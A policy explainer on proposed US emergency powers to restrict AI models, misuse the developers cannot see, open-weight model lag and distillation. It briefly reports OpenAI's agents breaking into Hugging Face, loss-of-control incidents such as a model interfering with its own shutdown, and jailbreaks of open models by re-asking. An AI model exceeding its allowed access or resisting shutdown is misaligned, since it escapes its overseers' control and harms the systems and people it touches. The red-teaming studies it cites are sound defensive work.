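On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, House members introduced two bills that would let officials restrict or stop a model.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would have to find that developing, releasing or internally using the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this risk much as the state laws do, but adds help in making cyber weapons. An order could restrict only some uses of the model. For example, it could stop a company from offering long hacking tasks to unverified users without affecting doctors and translators.

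The procedure has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

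Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order lapsed first, a court might never decide whether it was justified.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security act only after a "covered incident" had occurred. Most of the listed incidents concern loss of control, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown. One could include misuse, because it covers conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

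The bill's technical requirements would be more useful against misuse than its emergency power. Companies would have to be able to suspend a particular account or pattern of use that they or the department had identified as a risk, as well as shut the model down. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

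Anthropic circulated a third proposal privately in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under this draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that verify the largest developers' safeguards.

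| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, at the government's request |
| When they can act | When a catastrophic risk is present or impending | After a covered incident | When a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| When a court is involved | After a final order | After an order, if the company appeals within 60 days | Before the government can block the model |
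| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the House, not law | Introduced in the House, not law | A draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |

### How fast would an emergency order be?

Officials have to learn of a danger before they can issue an order, even one that takes effect on delivery. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the developer used all 72 hours, and officials needed one day to understand the report and another to prepare an order, the model would stay in use for five days. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), independent verifiers would also have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, which is a long time when the risk is imminent.

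The bill's definition of an incident would at least make some reports come earlier, because a company would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. But Pistillo and colleagues argue that policymakers can't use emergency orders properly without a clear and consistent view of what is happening inside the companies. Companies now choose what to disclose about their use of AI agents, and each uses its own measures.

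Emergency orders are also poorly suited to most misuse. If one criminal uses a model to hack hospitals, the developer can close the account in minutes, and suspending the model for everyone would achieve little more. The government's power matters when anyone could repeat the misuse, for instance because a way around the safeguards is circulating online, or when the developer refuses to act.

### Should officials be able to act before a judge agrees?

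The argument for fast executive power is strongest when harm is irreversible and the developer might misjudge it. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a run related to the one that later attacked Hugging Face. A developer also loses money when it suspends a model. Officials may have intelligence about an attack that they can't share with the company, and people could die while the government waits for a court.

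However, the government has already acted quickly but badly. Its June order on Fable 5 led Anthropic to take the model offline for almost three weeks over a bypass whose results much weaker models could match. The bypass probably would not have met the FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would authorise emergency orders, but it would also limit improvised action by making its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on that ground.

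Shutdowns can harm people who depend on an AI model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises concerns about business continuity, and a hospital that used the model to defend its network would face the same problem. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup system or an earlier model. Political abuse is harder to guard against. An administration could threaten a company it disliked with a 45-day suspension, and even an unjustified order might cost the company many customers. IFP proposes that near-term AI policy avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

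A court requirement need not delay action by weeks, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day in other urgent cases. But a judge would need evidence, and at the start of an emergency the government may have little more than a worrying report and a developer's guess about the cause. Anthropic's draft would therefore give companies the most protection when officials are least certain.

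The need for speed justifies issuing an order without a judge, but not keeping it in force for 45 days without review. Congress could let a provisional order take effect at once and have a court review it within a week. An order limited to the dangerous use would do less damage if it proved mistaken, so officials should have to explain why a narrower order wouldn't work before suspending a whole model.

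### The bills after the November elections

Neither bill had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by the middle of that month, but none had reached the House floor. If the current Congress doesn't pass the two emergency bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

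Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. Both emergency bills have bipartisan sponsors, which should improve their chances of being reintroduced.

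Whether federal law should override state laws is a harder dispute. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors aimed this clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes the Illinois measure as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that technology companies want a single national set of rules but lost a Senate fight over overriding state laws. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part because its wording was "not precise enough".

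Congress can draft bills quickly. The core of the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Putting it into effect would take longer. If a new Congress passed the same text and it became law on 1 March 2027, officials would have until 28 August, 401 days after the bill was introduced, to set up the reporting system. If the length of task that models can do doubles every 120 days, it would grow about tenfold in those 401 days.

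The law would then need to keep up with later models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the amounts of computing power and spending that bring a company under the rules, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply, Congress would have to change the law again. California reviews its main definitions every year, but officials can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's new office can adopt rules itself and consider new reporting requirements, which should be quicker.

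### The private warnings about cryptography

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. No attack had taken place, so nothing in the state laws' definition of an incident would have required a report. The public part of the story unfolded in less than a week:

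- On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers published its assessment in the same month, so it had presumably seen the work beforehand. It found that the new attack did not break the US standards.
- On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it had assessed the published results and remained confident in its standards.
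- In the same week, US officials urged organisations to replace some cryptography faster because of separate, unpublished discoveries about systems now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).
- In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.
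- On 5 December, the companies issued their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

These dates show when the public learned of the warnings, not when the government did, so they don't show how quickly the companies came forward. Still, the informal route let officials warn people to replace vulnerable systems before anyone was known to have attacked them, which incident reporting can't do.

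That route depends on the companies' goodwill. They were free to keep the discoveries to themselves, and they could decline the agency's request to pause. A less careful developer might do both. Secrecy also forces defenders to decide how urgently to replace their systems without knowing exactly what is wrong. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies.

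Informal warnings work best when the developer understands what it has discovered and has reason to share it. They are less reliable when the news is embarrassing, for example when a classifier has been off for eleven months. A legal duty to report is most valuable in those cases, but it would have to cover failed safeguards as well as disasters.

### Arrangements to make before an emergency

Companies and officials could avoid much of the delay in an emergency by settling questions beforehand, such as whom to call and what would justify restricting a model.

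The RAISE Act requires each large developer to give the state three named contacts, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. If each contact had a 70% chance of answering at night, at least one would answer 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), provided no shared holiday or network failure made all three unavailable. Developers also need a list of government contacts, since a developer with urgent news may not know whether to call the Commerce Department, Homeland Security or the National Security Agency. IFP wants the White House to define each agency's role. It also recommends giving CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly.

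If Congress passed both emergency bills unchanged, they could add to the confusion. The FRONTIER Act is meant to be the only route for restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which might conflict with Homeland Security's powers.

Companies also need contacts at other companies. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. If Hugging Face had been able to send technical details to every leading developer's security team and ask each to search its logs, OpenAI might have found the cause sooner.

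Governments and developers could decide faster if they agreed in advance on what would trigger a response. They might agree that if a public jailbreak reaches a certain severity, the developer will send the affected requests to a weaker model within an hour and then call officials. They could also agree on the test a repair must pass before normal service returns. Anthropic and the government had no such agreement when the Fable 5 bypass came to light.

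Rehearsals would show whether these plans work. An agency could send a developer a realistic but fictional report at 6 p.m. on a Friday and measure how long it took to reach someone with authority, identify the affected accounts and restrict a test copy of the model. The developer could test the agency in the same way. Using a copy would avoid disrupting customers but would not reveal every problem a real shutdown could cause.

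Growing review times could warn officials before an emergency begins. Suppose a company's staff can review 50 flags a week, and arrivals rise from 50 to 60 a week. After a 13-week quarter, 130 flags are waiting, and a new one will wait about 18 days if staff read them in order. The company is then unlikely to catch fast misuse, even if no serious harm has happened yet. Both state laws already provide for large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Adding review times for internal and customer activity to these summaries would be fairly easy, and monthly figures would give an earlier warning.

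An average could hide the worst delays, so officials should also ask for the age of the oldest unread serious flag. A company could improve both figures by sending fewer flags to people or by reading them carelessly. Publishing the number of flags and the results of tests with planted cases would make either practice easier to spot. Officials could set a limit in advance on how long serious flags may wait. If waits exceed it, the company must add reviewers, let software pause more activity, or restrict the riskiest uses until waits fall back within the limit.

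## What about AI use that no developer can see?

Developers can't see what people do with a model that runs on someone else's machines, usually an open-weight model. A company can also copy some of Claude's abilities by training its own model on Claude's answers, and Anthropic can't monitor the people who use that model.

### The surveillance platform in Mali

Anthropic reports that a Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, built a platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three Malian mobile networks, collecting call records, texts and voice calls. It recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards and flags those who use encryption. A language model can write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the builder removed the check for one from the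 part that writes the dossiers.

Claude helped to write the software but doesn't run it. The platform uses a language model on the customer's own machines, so the ban stopped the builder's design work but not the surveillance. Anthropic could have prevented the surveillance only by recognising the project while the builder was still working on it, and the company doesn't say how long it took to do so. Defences outside the AI system are also weak here, because the customer was part of the state and didn't have to fear the police as a private company would if it tapped a whole country's phones.

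### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer can't regain control of a model after publishing its weights. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often train it to stop. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, occasionally refused hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals just by asking again. A security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

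Hosting companies can still see some use of open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 160 gigabytes of memory, several times what a gaming graphics card holds. People without such hardware can rent the model from a hosting company, which could run classifiers and close accounts much as a developer does. But criminals can choose a host that doesn't check, and capable models are becoming easier to run on personal hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

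Scale AI, which sells safety testing to AI developers, measured how readily models help with hacking. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts in September. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model classified an answer as a violation if it served an attack rather than a defence and was specific enough to act on.

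The leading open-weight model gave such answers to 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts. Scale AI doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison, and the results depend on a single automated judge. Each prompt was a single message, so the test leaves out attackers who spread a task over a long conversation. A determined criminal could probably get such answers from the open-weight model more than 44% of the time, because they can remove its remaining refusals.

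### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model that answers everything is less dangerous if it isn't very capable. The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to find the older closed model that an open one matches and count the months between their releases. The table gives estimates from AISI for GLM-5.2; from Epoch AI for GLM-5.3 and general ability; from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) for task length; and from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

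| Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Separate hacking skills | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking, on a combined index | 6–7 months |
| Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Best open models | Length of tasks they can do | About 4.4 months |
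| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

In AISI's tests, open models' lag on hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. CAISI (2026) independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, at hacking. But the lag may be longer on tests that developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones.

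It is also unclear how long open-weight models will take to match a jump as large as Claude Mythos Preview's. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well below the newest frontier models at hacking in July. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February 2026, which is also before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have been due in October or November. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce that jump.

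### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, is a common and legitimate way to make a small model from a large one. Anthropic objects to companies doing it secretly with Claude. Its September 2026 report attributes such campaigns to seven companies based in China and gives the number of exchanges for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

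| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

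Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. China's government has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Copying on this scale ought to be easier to notice than most misuse. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about one every 100 seconds from each account, day and night. It was harder to stop, because when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts from data vendors that got them from services reselling access to Claude. Anthropic could ban those resellers but not recover the transcripts they had already sold.

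Safeguards against misuse hindered some copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. A company with weak safeguards can therefore shorten the lag for everyone.

Blocking dangerous subjects isn't a complete defence, however. In Anthropic's research, training a model on copied answers could help it gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about either, because the model had learned to reason better. The model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards along with those abilities. If its developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can add reliable safeguards later.

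### Toner's argument that restrictions only buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that keeping dangerous AI models out of most people's hands indefinitely is the wrong response. She accepts that AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or create biological weapons, that some people will try, and that one success could be catastrophic. Her reason is that, although the best models cost more to train each year, matching a level of ability that someone has already reached soon becomes far cheaper. Toner writes that a task often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a gaming laptop in only a couple of years.

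Misuse usually requires a model with a fixed level of ability, so a model that can help a novice make smallpox is just as dangerous after a better model comes out. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. Inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land and would still miss some.

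A simple calculation shows why restrictions buy less time than one might expect. If it costs C to reproduce an ability, the cost falls by a factor of k each year, and a criminal group can spend B, then the group can afford the ability after t years:

t = ln(C/B) / ln k

Suppose C is $100 million, B is $100,000 and k is 10. The group has to wait three years, and a restriction that makes the ability ten times as expensive to reproduce adds only one more year. The wait could be shorter, because the group doesn't need to train anything if a richer company publishes the weights. In that case, the lag of a few months is a better guide to the wait than the cost of training.

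Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She supports delaying the release of open models with equivalent abilities to lengthen it, and forecasting dangerous abilities so that defenders can start earlier. She concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

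### What defenders can do with the time

With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help.

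An open-weight model can now do similar work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received the updates containing them. A defender who spends four months finding and repairing flaws can therefore lose much of the benefit in the days between publishing a fix and delivering it.

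Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens, and checks the customer before shipping anything suspicious. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, because a person with perfect instructions still needs the material. But a buyer can avoid screening by finding one supplier that doesn't do it. Toner therefore also recommends stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses.

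Governments can prepare too, by helping the operators of power and water systems improve their security and by planning how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. Hospitals can practise working without their computers. Banks can delay a customer's first large payment to an unfamiliar account, which gives staff a chance to stop a fraud even if nobody can see the model that wrote the scam messages. People are still detecting misuse in such cases, but by looking at payments and orders instead of conversations.

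### How much time is enough?

Defenders have enough time if they can finish before a comparable model becomes downloadable. For software, that means both writing and installing the fixes. Suppose a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems receive a fix each month. After four months, 41% would still be vulnerable (0.8⁴), after seven months 21%, and after a year 7%. Getting below 5% in four months would require fixing 53% of the remaining systems each month.

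The number of bugs fixed is a poor measure of readiness, because it doesn't show how many systems are still exposed. It would be better to have authorised testers attack copies of hospital, bank and power-company networks with the best closed model. Networks that can't withstand that model today probably won't withstand an open one in four to seven months. Regulators could test DNA suppliers by placing disguised orders that ought to raise an alarm and counting how many suppliers ship them.

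Biological defences will probably take much longer to develop than the several months the lag allows. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, limits on releasing weights would help most in biology.

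### The case for tighter limits

A developer can't undo a mistaken release of an open-weight model. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in June and put it back three weeks later with another classifier, but Z.ai can't recall copies of GLM-5.3. Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, points out that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The White House's voluntary review reportedly covers only closed models, so open-weight releases may get the least scrutiny even though they are the hardest to reverse.

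Amodei doesn't want a ban on open-weight models, and he thinks that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing to stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with controls on chip exports and action against large-scale copying. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open ones, so it would benefit from limits on its open competitors. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company just wants to ban everything that makes open models good.

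Developers outside the United States have shown some willingness to delay releasing model weights. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. An analyst at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. But at the rate in the example above, two weeks would give defenders time to fix only 11% of the vulnerable systems.

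### What limits would cost

Open-weight models let a hospital or law firm use AI without sending confidential records to another company. They are also often much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone.

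Open models also spread power. Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' production use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* recounts that in July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 200 other companies signed a letter warning that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Fable 5's customers had experienced such a failure a month earlier, when the model went offline. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that activists need models beyond the control of authoritarian states, but the Mali platform shows that such states can use local models too.

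Limits that applied only to models with tested, dangerous abilities would preserve most of these benefits, since a cassava model doesn't need hacking ability. Hacking is harder to restrict without losing benefits, because defenders need the same ability. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. For hacking, a delay based on how many important systems have been patched seems better than a permanent restriction. By contrast, few people would lose much if a developer withheld the weights of a model that could help a novice start a pandemic for years, while vaccines and DNA screening caught up.

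Either limit would last only until another developer published an equivalent model. Amodei therefore wants testing to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China's government has reason to fear them too.
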